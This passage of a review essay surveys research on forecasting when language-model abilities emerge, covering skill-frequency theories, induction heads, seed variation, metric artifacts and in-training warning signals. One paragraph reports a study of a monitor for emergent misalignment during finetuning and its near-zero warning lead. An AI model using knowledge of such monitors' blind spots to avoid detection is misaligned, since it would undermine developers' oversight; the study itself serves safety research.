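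Nam and colleagues' forecasts meet most of the requirements that Howe set for forecasts of copying, since they specify a skill, a measure and a point on a scale. This was much easier for parity problems than it would be for language, because Nam and colleagues chose the frequencies, every skill was equally hard, and no skill depended on another.

In language, the order in which skills are learned may not depend on frequency alone. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which learning one skill starts only when another is complete. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to training time. In the example, skill 500 would be learned after twice as much training as skill 250, whereas the quantization model implies four times as much. According to the paper, the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. If each token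 is used once, training time is proportional to data, so Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates can be used to check both models. The Domino model predicts a data exponent of 0.339 and the quantization model predicts 0.253. The measured exponent is 0.285, which lies between the two.

Some skills also build on others. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), studies of language-model checkpoints show that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A forecast for a composite ability would therefore need to account for its prerequisites. A forecast based only on how often text requires the ability itself could give a date that is far too early.

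### Skills that an architecture handles poorly

The quantization model doesn't account for architecture, so Merrill and colleagues extended it to explain why their hybrid learned faster than the transformer. They assume that each skill has probability ε of being one that a given architecture can't express. A skill that the architecture can express takes T examples and C parameters, and lowers the loss on its tokens by Δ. A skill that it can't express takes T′ ≥ T examples and C′ ≥ C parameters, and lowers the loss by Δ′ ≤ Δ.

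A model whose architecture can't express a skill can still make progress on it by memorising common cases. For example, a transformer could store the results of many short sequences of swaps. Memorising cases one by one should take more examples than learning a general rule.

Suppose that skill 500 is of this kind and takes 4,000 examples instead of 1,000. It then arrives after about 1.6 billion tokens instead of 410 million, which is when skill 1,000 would arrive if the architecture could express it. In this theory, the architecture only delays the skill, at least for the lengths found in ordinary text, whereas the proofs concern tasks that an architecture will never solve at every length.

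Merrill and colleagues prove what these assumptions imply for the average loss. With L₀ as the loss on tokens whose skill the model lacks, the results are:

$$L_\infty=L_0-(1-\epsilon)\Delta-\epsilon\Delta'$$

$$L(N)-L_\infty\;\propto\;(L_0-L_\infty)\,\bigl(C+\epsilon(C'-C)\bigr)^{\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

$$L(D)-L_\infty\;\propto\;\Bigl((1-\epsilon)\,\Delta\,T^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}}+\epsilon\,\Delta'\,T'^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}}\Bigr)\,D^{-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}}$$

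The architecture affects the coefficients and possibly L∞, the loss that remains with unlimited resources. The exponents depend only on α, which is a property of the text. For example, if α is 1 and an architecture makes 10% of skills each take four times as many examples to learn equally well, the data coefficient rises by 10%. The model then needs 21% more text to reach a given loss.

If the transformer learned some skills less well even with unlimited data (Δ′ < Δ), its loss would level off at a higher value. If those skills took more parameters (C′ > C), its coefficient for parameters in the scaling law would be higher. Merrill and colleagues found a clear difference only in the coefficient for data, so the version of the theory that fits best has T′ > T, C′ = C and Δ′ = Δ. In that version, the transformer needs more examples of some skills but no more parameters, and eventually learns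 them just as well. The researchers caution that more precise measurements could change this.

The best-fitting version weakens two of their arguments. They justify the extra examples by supposing that the model memorises cases in a large lookup table, but such a table should take extra parameters too. They also suggest that a more expressive model learns even ordinary skills faster because it saves parameters on the others. If C′ equals C, it saves no parameters, and the hybrid's faster progress on MMLU would have to come from skills that the transformer can't express. No one has shown that exam questions depend on such skills.

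The measured coefficients also can't determine how long any skill will be delayed. The transformer's data coefficient was 13% higher than the hybrid's. If the hybrid can express every skill and the exponent is 0.22, as in the same fit, the transformer might be unable to express 38% of skills and need four times as many examples for each of those, or it might be unable to express 4% and need a thousand times as many. Both fit the average equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts of when a transformer will acquire one of these skills. The theory also treats expressibility as random for each skill, so only proofs or experiments can identify the affected skills.

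### Shares of neurons

In the quantization model, a larger network adds new skills and leaves the old ones unchanged. In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose that a larger network instead improves all its skills together. They treat neurons as a resource that a network divides among subtasks. They conjecture that the loss on a subtask is inversely proportional to the number of neurons allocated to it, and that each subtask's share of the neurons stays constant as the network grows wider.

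Song and colleagues based the first conjecture on a network with 1,000 neurons in one layer, trained to compute x². A penalty on the size of the weights discouraged the network from using more neurons than it needed. As they made the task more important relative to the penalty, the network used more neurons, and its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number in use. They got similar results for most other functions they tried.

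Song and colleagues then trained a network to compute the squares of two separate inputs, weighting the error on the first square three times as heavily as the error on the second. Each neuron contributed to only one of the squares, and the ratio between the sizes of the two groups of neurons stayed at about 2.35 over a wide range of settings. They suggest that a constant ratio may be the best way to divide the neurons. If each error is inversely proportional to the number of neurons assigned to it, the best ratio is constant, but it is the square root of 3, or about 1.7, so optimal division explains why the ratio is stable better than it explains why it is 2.35.

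Song and colleagues kept the width of the network fixed in that experiment and increased the number of neurons in use by changing the weight of the task, so their claim about wider networks is an extrapolation. They support it with the scaling law for language models. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so a loss proportional to 1/width falls as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 1/3. This is close to the 0.339 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. But the quantization model can also match the measured exponent by setting α to 0.339, so the agreement doesn't help to choose between the two theories.

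The quantization and resource models lead to opposite forecasts for a rare ability. In the quantization model, a small network completely lacks skill 500, and a network above a certain size has it. In the resource model, a small network already performs the skill badly, and doubling the width halves the error. If the resource model is right, researchers could extrapolate from a sensitive test on small networks. The two theories may apply at different stages, since the error in the first experiment fell steeply when the number of neurons in use suddenly jumped, but more generally followed the 1/N rule. Researchers could compare the theories by counting the neurons that work on one known ability in networks of increasing width.

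### A single equation for all constraints

In *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models*, Marín (2025) tried to combine every constraint on a model's abilities in one equation, adapted from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's formula for how existing elements combine to make new ones possible. At each step, the equation multiplies the number of possible combinations of vocabulary items of each size by a constraint factor, then sums the results. It repeats this sum for each level of language, from words to narratives, and adds the total to the states the model could already reach. The constraint factor is the product of three constraints, from architecture, training data and context. Marín multiplied them by analogy with chains of enzyme reactions, in which every step has to work.

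No one could calculate a threshold for an ability from this equation, which includes neither the number of training tokens nor the frequency of any task. Marín defines the training-data constraint by the amount of computation that attention requires, which is a feature of the architecture. The resource limit depends on a weighted sum of three resource requirements, but the derivation includes no method for fitting the weights to data, so anyone applying the equation has to choose them.

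Marín's tests can't make up for this weakness. They compared three models of 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters on 270 school mathematics questions, labelled easy, medium or hard by their position in the dataset. Models so close in size can't show what emerges with scale, and a question's position is a doubtful measure of its difficulty. Marín also predicts that relaxing one constraint helps little unless the others are relaxed too, which would be worth testing with better methods. Similarly, in the quantization model, more data adds no skills to a network with no spare parameters.

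### Knowledge and reasoning

Researchers have measured how some design choices divide a model's resources between stored knowledge and reasoning. To measure knowledge, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models in 2024 on invented biographies, whose information they could count in bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. At the higher rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

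A birth date within a 200-year span carries about 16 bits. Storing a million birth dates would take about 8 million parameters if each one appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 16 million if each appeared 100 times. In the quantization model, examples and parameters limit skills separately, but Allen-Zhu and Li's results show that one can substitute for the other, because facts repeated more often in training need fewer parameters.

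Mixture-of-experts models can gain parameters without a proportional increase in computation. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's models with 32 experts, a token used under 9% of the parameters, yet the model stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary transformer. Adding experts therefore lets a model store more knowledge with little extra computation per token.

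Adding experts seems to help reasoning less than memorisation. When Jelassi and co-authors increased the number of experts in 2024 while keeping the parameters used per token fixed, memorisation kept improving but reasoning levelled off. They also proved that models below a certain width cannot solve some graph problems with any number of experts, although a slightly wider ordinary transformer can.

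This pattern is hard to see in models from different developers. Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid, which uses all of its 7 billion parameters for each token, with Kimi Linear, a mixture-of-experts hybrid that uses only 3 billion of its 48 billion. Both were trained on about 6 trillion tokens, and Kimi Linear took less than half as much training computation. It still scored higher on a set of mathematics tests, with 68.5 to Olmo Hybrid's 55.1. But the two models had different training data, as Merrill and colleagues point out, and that may matter more for mathematics than the number of parameters used per token. A forecast based on Jelassi and co-authors' result should predict what happens when a developer adds experts and changes nothing else.

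Looping, or running the same layers several times, adds depth but no parameters, so it has roughly the opposite effect to adding experts. The looped Ouro models (Zhu et al., 2025), with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. In controlled experiments, looping left storage at about 2 bits per parameter but made models better at combining stored facts. Both results would be expected if knowledge depends on the number of parameters and reasoning on depth.

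Developers face a similar choice when they divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Roberts and co-authors found in 2025 that the best division depends on the ability: answering knowledge questions benefited more from a larger model, and writing code benefited more from additional text. The difference remained after they adjusted the mix of training data. Developers usually choose the model size that gives the lowest loss on a sample of held-out text, but changing the mix of skills in that sample could change the best number of parameters by nearly 50%. A developer who minimises average loss may therefore favour one kind of ability over the other without intending to.

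These results support forecasts of whether a broad class of abilities, such as reasoning, will improve or worsen. But reasoning includes tasks as different as school arithmetic and graph search, and none of the measurements shows how large a model must be before it can do a particular one.

### The frequency, threshold and cost of a real ability

To calculate when a real model will acquire a particular ability, a forecaster would need to know how often the training text requires that ability, how many examples the model needs to learn it and how many parameters it uses. No method yet provides these numbers for a specific real-world ability before a model has learned it.

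Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting abilities from their frequency, but their method of finding skills can't do this. It groups tokens that a trained model predicts well, so it finds only skills that the model already has. For some abilities, researchers could count examples directly, such as three-digit additions in a corpus. But a model may also learn addition from receipts, tables and worked solutions, and no one knows how much each contributes. It isn't clear what to count for the ability to find security flaws in software.

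The number of examples needed is also hard to estimate. Nam and colleagues could apply the figure of 800 from one skill to four others because all five were the same kind of parity problem. Real abilities differ in difficulty, and some depend on others. Training methods also matter. Bai and colleagues' small transformer learned to multiply only with written working, so its threshold did not depend on multiplication alone.

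A forecaster can come closest to estimating all three numbers for isolated facts. They can count how often a text mentions a fact, estimate its content in bits, and use Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter to estimate how many parameters it needs. These estimates are still imperfect, because real documents express the same fact in many ways and a model with too little room for everything has to lose some of it. No equivalent figure exists for procedures such as following swaps or multiplying numbers.

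## Watching abilities form during training

A forecaster who can't calculate in advance when an ability will appear may still get some warning by watching the training run. This has worked best for copying, because researchers know which parts of a network do the copying and in what order those parts form.

### Induction heads

Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head selects earlier tokens in its own way. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the head finds the token that followed "Mrs" last time and makes "Dursley" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) identifies these heads by testing them on random tokens repeated twice, so the head has to work for pairs that did not appear in training. Induction heads can also make predictions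 worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, a model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after it formed induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Attention compares a query, which describes what to look for, with the key of each earlier position, which describes that position. At the second "Mrs", the useful position is the one that holds "Dursley", but the word "Dursley" alone doesn't show that "Mrs" came before it. The previous-token head adds this information by copying each token into the position after it. The induction head can then search for a position that follows "Mrs".

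In a one-layer model, all the heads work on the original tokens, so no head can use another's results. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a limit that follows from this. The proof uses an input that alternates markers with random bits and ends in a question mark. One of the markers is also a question mark, and the model has to output the bit that follows it. In a single layer, the weight on each bit depends only on that bit and its position, so the bits' combined contribution is the same wherever the question-mark marker is. That contribution must therefore contain enough information to recover any of the bits. As a result, the number of heads, times the numbers per head, times the bits of precision per number, must grow in proportion to the input length. With two layers, one head in each is enough, and only the precision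 has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

This bound is as loose as the counting argument for recall. A layer with eight heads of 64 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, satisfies it for inputs of tens of thousands of tokens. Yet Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models on texts of about 500 tokens. The lack of information about which token came before each one explains this failure better than the size limit does.

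Olsson and colleagues used this explanation to make a forecast. If one-layer models fail only because their keys don't describe the previous token, then changing the keys should give them the ability. They added one trainable number α to each head, which blends each position's key with the key before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The function σ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. As they had predicted, one-layer models with blended keys became much better at using earlier text, and deeper models improved earlier in training than they had without blended keys. Like the swap setting in the Olmo networks, this very small design change added a specific ability that theory had identified.

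In ordinary models with two or more layers, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models went from predicting a text's 500th token better than its 50th by under 0.15 nats to doing so by about 0.4 nats. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all of this advantage disappeared. For large models, they could show only that the two changes happened together.

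### Differences between seeds

Two runs with the same design and data can end with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers, changing only the random seed within each size. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded on the longer numbers and a group that failed, with few in between.

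As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A jump between two model sizes can therefore come from a steady change in the chance of success. Suppose the chances at four increasing sizes are 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size will first see the ability at the smallest size 10% of the time, at the second 27%, at the third 38% and at the largest 23%. Some of the difference between the sizes at which GPT-3 and LaMDA learned arithmetic could be due to this kind of luck, but nobody has trained either model enough times to check.

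The experiments also showed real thresholds, but at smaller network sizes than a typical run would suggest. On addition, highly accurate runs first appeared at three layers, a size at which most runs still failed. On a counting task, no one-layer network of any width handled sequences longer than those in training. With four layers, successful runs on that task kept improving as the networks became wider, but average accuracy fell and then rose because the chance of success did the same. A forecaster who extrapolated from the average would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

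The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The usual objection to emergence, that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps, therefore doesn't explain these results.

To test larger models without training each one from scratch, researchers randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models, then trained them on news mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, some of the half-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all learned the format. The training losses showed no such split, so nobody could have used them to identify the failed runs. Randomising two layers only approximates independent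 training, however, and may give a poor estimate of how much results vary by chance in a full-sized run.

### Attention patterns as a bottleneck

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Tests included completing the second copy of a string, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name to finish a sentence about John and Mary. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to copy the string, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds.

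For each successful run, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that answered correctly with the one before it. They copied attention patterns (the weight each token gives to each earlier one) from heads in the later checkpoint to the same heads in the earlier checkpoint, leaving the parameters unchanged. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right tokens.

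This helps explain the jump but can't forecast it, because the patterns come from a model that already has the ability. The tests also used single prompts, and a model learned different prompts for the same task at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of influential heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, about five times the overlap expected by chance. It is therefore less clear when a model learned "copying" as a whole than when it learned one prompt.

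Baherwani and colleagues then designed tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, a transformer receives a row of random bits and must output a second row where each bit is the parity of a fixed selection from the first. With rows of 8 bits, a one-layer transformer learned the task however many bits each selection contained. With 16, it had trouble when the selections contained about half the row. With 32, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each selection was a single bit or the whole row.

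In the other task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before, and the model has to infer which of 256 rules applies. The attention pattern is simple, but models took longer to learn it as the rows grew, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct pattern, learning began after about 100 steps regardless of row length. This is strong evidence that the difficulty of finding the pattern held the models back.

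More heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches for a pattern separately. Larger heads helped only up to a point. With the total width fixed at 128, a network with 128 heads of one number each could still learn the parity task, but it was slower on the rows of cells, where a head probably needs room to store information about the rule. A designer could therefore forecast that a network will learn such patterns faster if the same width is split among more heads, but would have to find the smallest useful head size by experiment.

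Extra layers made the parity task harder. Networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps, although in principle they could use the one-layer solution and leave the other layers unused. The correct patterns in both tasks depend only on position. Baherwani and colleagues caution that patterns that depend on the content of tokens, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

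### Formulas for timing

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived the length of such a plateau for a simplified attention layer. The input has T tokens, each a list of d numbers, and the answer depends only on the last token. Attention starts out uniform, so the useful token gets a share of 1/T. The layer's other weights therefore receive only a weak signal about what to do with that token, and until they have learned something, attention has no reason to concentrate on it. After that, progress in each speeds up the other, and the loss drops sharply. The time until the loss has fallen to a fraction 1 − ε of its starting value is

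$$t_\varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right)$$

Ignoring the logarithm, which grows slowly, doubling the input length T doubles the wait, and doubling d multiplies it by about 1.4. If the useful token appears B times in the input, T/B replaces T, so repetition shortens the wait.

In an actual two-layer transformer, all of these effects had the predicted direction but not the predicted size. Doubling the length multiplied the wait before the ability appeared by 1.7, and doubling d multiplied it by 2.4. On associative recall, which a transformer solves with an induction head, doubling the number of key-value pairs multiplied the wait by almost 5. Zucchet and colleagues suggest the effect is so large because two attention patterns have to form together. Repetition within the input made the ability appear up to four times as fast, but with too much repetition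 the model learned shortcuts that failed on data without it. Since the exponents also depend on the optimiser and the architecture, a forecaster would have to remeasure them for each new setting.

For induction heads in ordinary text, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula that needs only two settings from the training plan:

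$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

U is the number of updates before induction heads begin to form, B is now the number of sequences in each update, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters and updates of 500 to 2,000,000 tokens. These same runs determined the formula's constants, so the correlation measures how well the formula fits them, not how well it forecasts new runs.

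The Pythia models provide a rough check. They train on about 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, so the formula predicts that induction heads will form after about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe measured five Pythia models and found almost no sign of induction heads at 1.07 billion tokens and strong ones at 2.1 billion. The prediction is therefore at least 20% too early for these models, even though Aoyama and colleagues included Pythia models in their fit. The estimate is still useful to a developer who has only a training plan.

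Model size had no significant effect in the formula, but Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned their tasks earlier. The findings may differ because those tasks need other attention patterns as well as induction heads.

The effect of longer inputs also seems to differ between studies. Longer inputs delayed the ability in Zucchet and colleagues' study and in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), but brought it forward in Aoyama and colleagues' study. Part of the disagreement comes from whether time is measured in updates or tokens. In the formula, doubling C reduces the number of updates by 35% but increases the number of tokens by 30%, because each update contains twice as many tokens. Longer stretches of natural text also contain more repeated pairs to learn from, which offsets the difficulty of searching through more tokens.

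Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all. They trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it the second time. According to their fitted boundary, if 10% of tokens are such recurrences, the same token must follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% are, the required rate rises to about 89%. A developer could measure both quantities in a dataset before training.

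In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) predict how a change in the data shifts when an ability emerges. They trained transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Any entity in a class can have any property of that class, but the training text contains only some of these combinations, so the model has to learn which unseen ones are valid.

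Suppose we link an entity and a property whenever they occur together. According to percolation theory, a large connected cluster appears once the number of links reaches roughly the square root of the number of possible pairs. Here that is about 4,000 links out of 16 million possible pairs. Lubana and colleagues propose that the model can start to generalise at this point. If so, four times as many properties should double the training needed.

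The model's knowledge of valid combinations followed this rule. A second ability, unscrambling sentences about these properties, was delayed much more. With four times as many properties, it took eight times as long to appear, and Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. Before they built the theory, they had already seen that extra properties delayed learning, and they tested the theory on the same runs. The theory is best at predicting a shift from a known starting point, and only for abilities that depend directly on the links.

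### Scored forecasts within a run

A formula based on the training plan predicts that an ability will appear at the same time in every run that follows the plan. Howe tried to forecast the differences in when 30 two-layer transformers trained on an identical plan would learn to copy. The warning sign was a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reaching 0.10, which typically happened 975 steps before the model learned to copy. Runs that reached this threshold earlier also tended to learn to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

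The loss rule gave a lead of only 50 steps, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight, so it mostly detected copying as it arrived. Small early improvements in copying had almost no correlation with when it arrived (−0.03), so someone who tested only the models' behaviour would have missed the warning.

Howe used half of the runs to set a range of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and tested it on the other half. Howe then publicly registered the rule before trying it on new configurations. The false alarms in the table come from separate runs in which copying could not develop.

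| Test | Rule | Copying began within the range | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same configuration, other seeds | Fixed delay | 15 of 15 | None in 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | Fixed delay | 10 of 10 | None in 3 |
| New artificial language | Fixed delay | 9 of 10 | None in 3 |
| New learning rate | Proportional delay | 5 of 5 | None |

Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional rule because the actual delay depends on the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to copying, so the revised forecast for copying is between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm.

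This version works under more conditions but is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a range from about 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the spread among the 30 original seeds. Nobody has explained the 84% figure, so it may differ for another ability or architecture.

Howe also designed a trap language to trigger false alarms. In the original language, each token depends only on the one before it, so a previous-token head is useful only for copying. In the trap language, the next token also depends on the token before the current one, so the head is useful for ordinary prediction too. The alarm therefore went off in all ten runs where copying could not develop.

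A combined rule that also requires an early improvement in copying at the same check raised no false alarms. In ten runs where copying could develop, it ranked them perfectly and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. With the right rule for each language, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 runs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

In larger public models, previous-token heads also form before copying appears. After 1 billion tokens, an OLMo 2 model had the heads but could not yet copy. Howe argues that researchers can't use public models to test forecasts for individual runs because each configuration has only one run. The ten Pythia seeds that Baherwani and colleagues used would solve that problem, but the developers saved no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when copying appears in the models Howe tested.

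*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) forecasts when induction heads will appear in six different models, rather than in different seeds. The method fixed its constants in advance and used one attention score from step 512, after 0.36% of training and before any of the models could copy. Its median error was 12.8%. A forecaster has to know which head to measure, because in a comparison of signals the known precursor gave an error of 8.7%, while randomly chosen heads gave 42.5%, no better than guessing.

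*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) uses a theoretical analysis to reach the opposite conclusion. It studies a single attention head as the amount of training data increases and finds that standard attention switches to copying abruptly and without warning, which would make the onset "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". But the successful forecasts used a signal from a different head in an earlier layer, which a theory of one head cannot include. The theory also gives a formula for the amount of data at which the switch should occur, so the onset could be predictable from the data and the design even if nothing in the head gave a warning.

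### Abilities without a known precursor

Howe's method requires a known precursor, which most abilities that worry developers lack. Precursors may still exist, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, points out that an ability can appear suddenly even when its mechanism develops gradually. Its example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule.

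Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 training runs of small networks. One signal didn't require anyone to specify what the network should learn, which would make it suitable for abilities whose mechanisms are unknown. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a new test. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting a change the experiment had made to training, not the coming ability.

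Another forecaster combined several measurements and gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning with few false alarms. When Howe changed the training method, the warning disappeared. The change disrupted the same measurements that had prevented false alarms. A company that adjusts its training recipe for each new model would face the same problem.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for a more worrying change, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. The monitor's false-alarm rate was only 2%, and all five false alarms came in runs that later crossed the danger threshold. But of 24 alarms, 4 came before the crossing, 16 at the crossing and 4 afterwards, so the median lead was zero steps. Such a monitor could let developers stop a run promptly but would give them almost no time to prepare.

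Even a good alarm during a training run comes after the developer has chosen the architecture and paid for part of the training. An alarm for copying, which large models learn in the first few per cent of training, would still leave most of the budget unspent, but an alarm for an ability that forms near the end would save little. Howe suggests that developers measure false alarms before a large run, using small models in which a particular ability can't form, as in the copying experiments. To do this for an ability such as finding software vulnerabilities, they would first have to work out which training examples produce it.

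## Extrapolating from small models to large ones

To forecast an ability before a large training run, developers train smaller models with the same recipe, test them and extend the trend. This works fairly well for average loss but is harder for a particular ability, because small models often score close to zero, which leaves no clear trend to extend.

### Jumps that come from exact-match scoring

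Some of those zeros come from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the score is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

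The other two columns show steady improvement, but a reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the first model lacked the ability and the third had it.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most reported cases of emergence arise in this way. They assumed that a model's loss per token falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N. If an answer has m tokens and all of them must be right, then

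$$\text{Accuracy}(N)\approx \exp\!\left(-m\,(c/N)^{a}\right)$$

where c and a are positive constants. The longer the answer, the larger a model has to be before its accuracy leaves zero. The average number of wrong tokens starts falling at much smaller sizes.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped at the largest model size. The same outputs improved gradually when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to correct each answer. The paper also added test questions, because a short test can't reliably detect a low success rate. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will score zero on about nine in ten 100-question tests. On the longer tests,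 every GPT-3 model did better than chance.

The pattern was similar in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, where over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched from multiple-choice accuracy to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

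We can test their formula's usefulness for forecasting on a well-known jump in three-digit addition. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. According to the formula, −ln(accuracy) is a power law in the number of parameters, N. It falls from 4.61 to 2.53 between the two smaller models, and extending that power law to 175 billion parameters gives 0.34, or an accuracy of 72%. So a forecaster with only the two low scores could have come within eight percentage points of the result. But the forecast depends heavily on the smallest score. If the 6-billion-parameter model had got 0.5% or 2% right, the forecast would have been 81% or 56%.

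### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Berti and colleagues think the case against emergence is weaker than it looks. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one digit is wrong, so the answer counts as nearly right by edit distance, although it is off by 7,000. The plots in which accuracy seems to rise smoothly have a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

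They also object to the threshold for counting a BIG-Bench result as emergent. The measure divides the range of scores by the typical difference between neighbouring models, and the ratio has to reach 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would reach only 8.5. That is also below the threshold of 20 that Berti and colleagues suggest, so the measure itself seems unsuitable for small families of models.

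Some jumps remain when the metric changes. Wei and colleagues had already found sharp improvements on a few tasks with metrics that give partial credit, including translating French and identifying chemical elements. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and co-authors found loss thresholds on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam that remained when they used the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found jumps under a continuous metric on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Differences between random seeds can also produce such jumps.

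In another example, from 2025, Xinran Gu and co-authors mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mix, models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The threshold also appeared in the loss, so the scoring can't have created it. Models seem to use their limited capacity for web text until the biographies are common enough that storing them reduces the loss more.

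Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transitions in the scores of several thousand public models on twelve benchmarks. But those models differ in training data and recipe, and pooling them would blur any threshold that varies between recipes.

A smooth metric is also not enough to predict how often a model will complete whole tasks. A program with one wrong line may not run, and Snell and colleagues point out that the results policymakers care about are often all-or-nothing. To predict complete successes from partial credit, a forecaster has to know how errors cluster. A model that gets 95% of steps right will complete about 60% of ten-step problems if its errors are independent, but it could complete nearly 95% if they all fall in the same few answers.

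### Early forecasts

In the best-known early forecast, OpenAI recorded a prediction, before GPT-4 finished training, of how often it would pass HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was close for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

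The technical report on GPT-4 (2023) also describes a trend that reversed. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was wise when a good bet lost or a bad one won. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right, so a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

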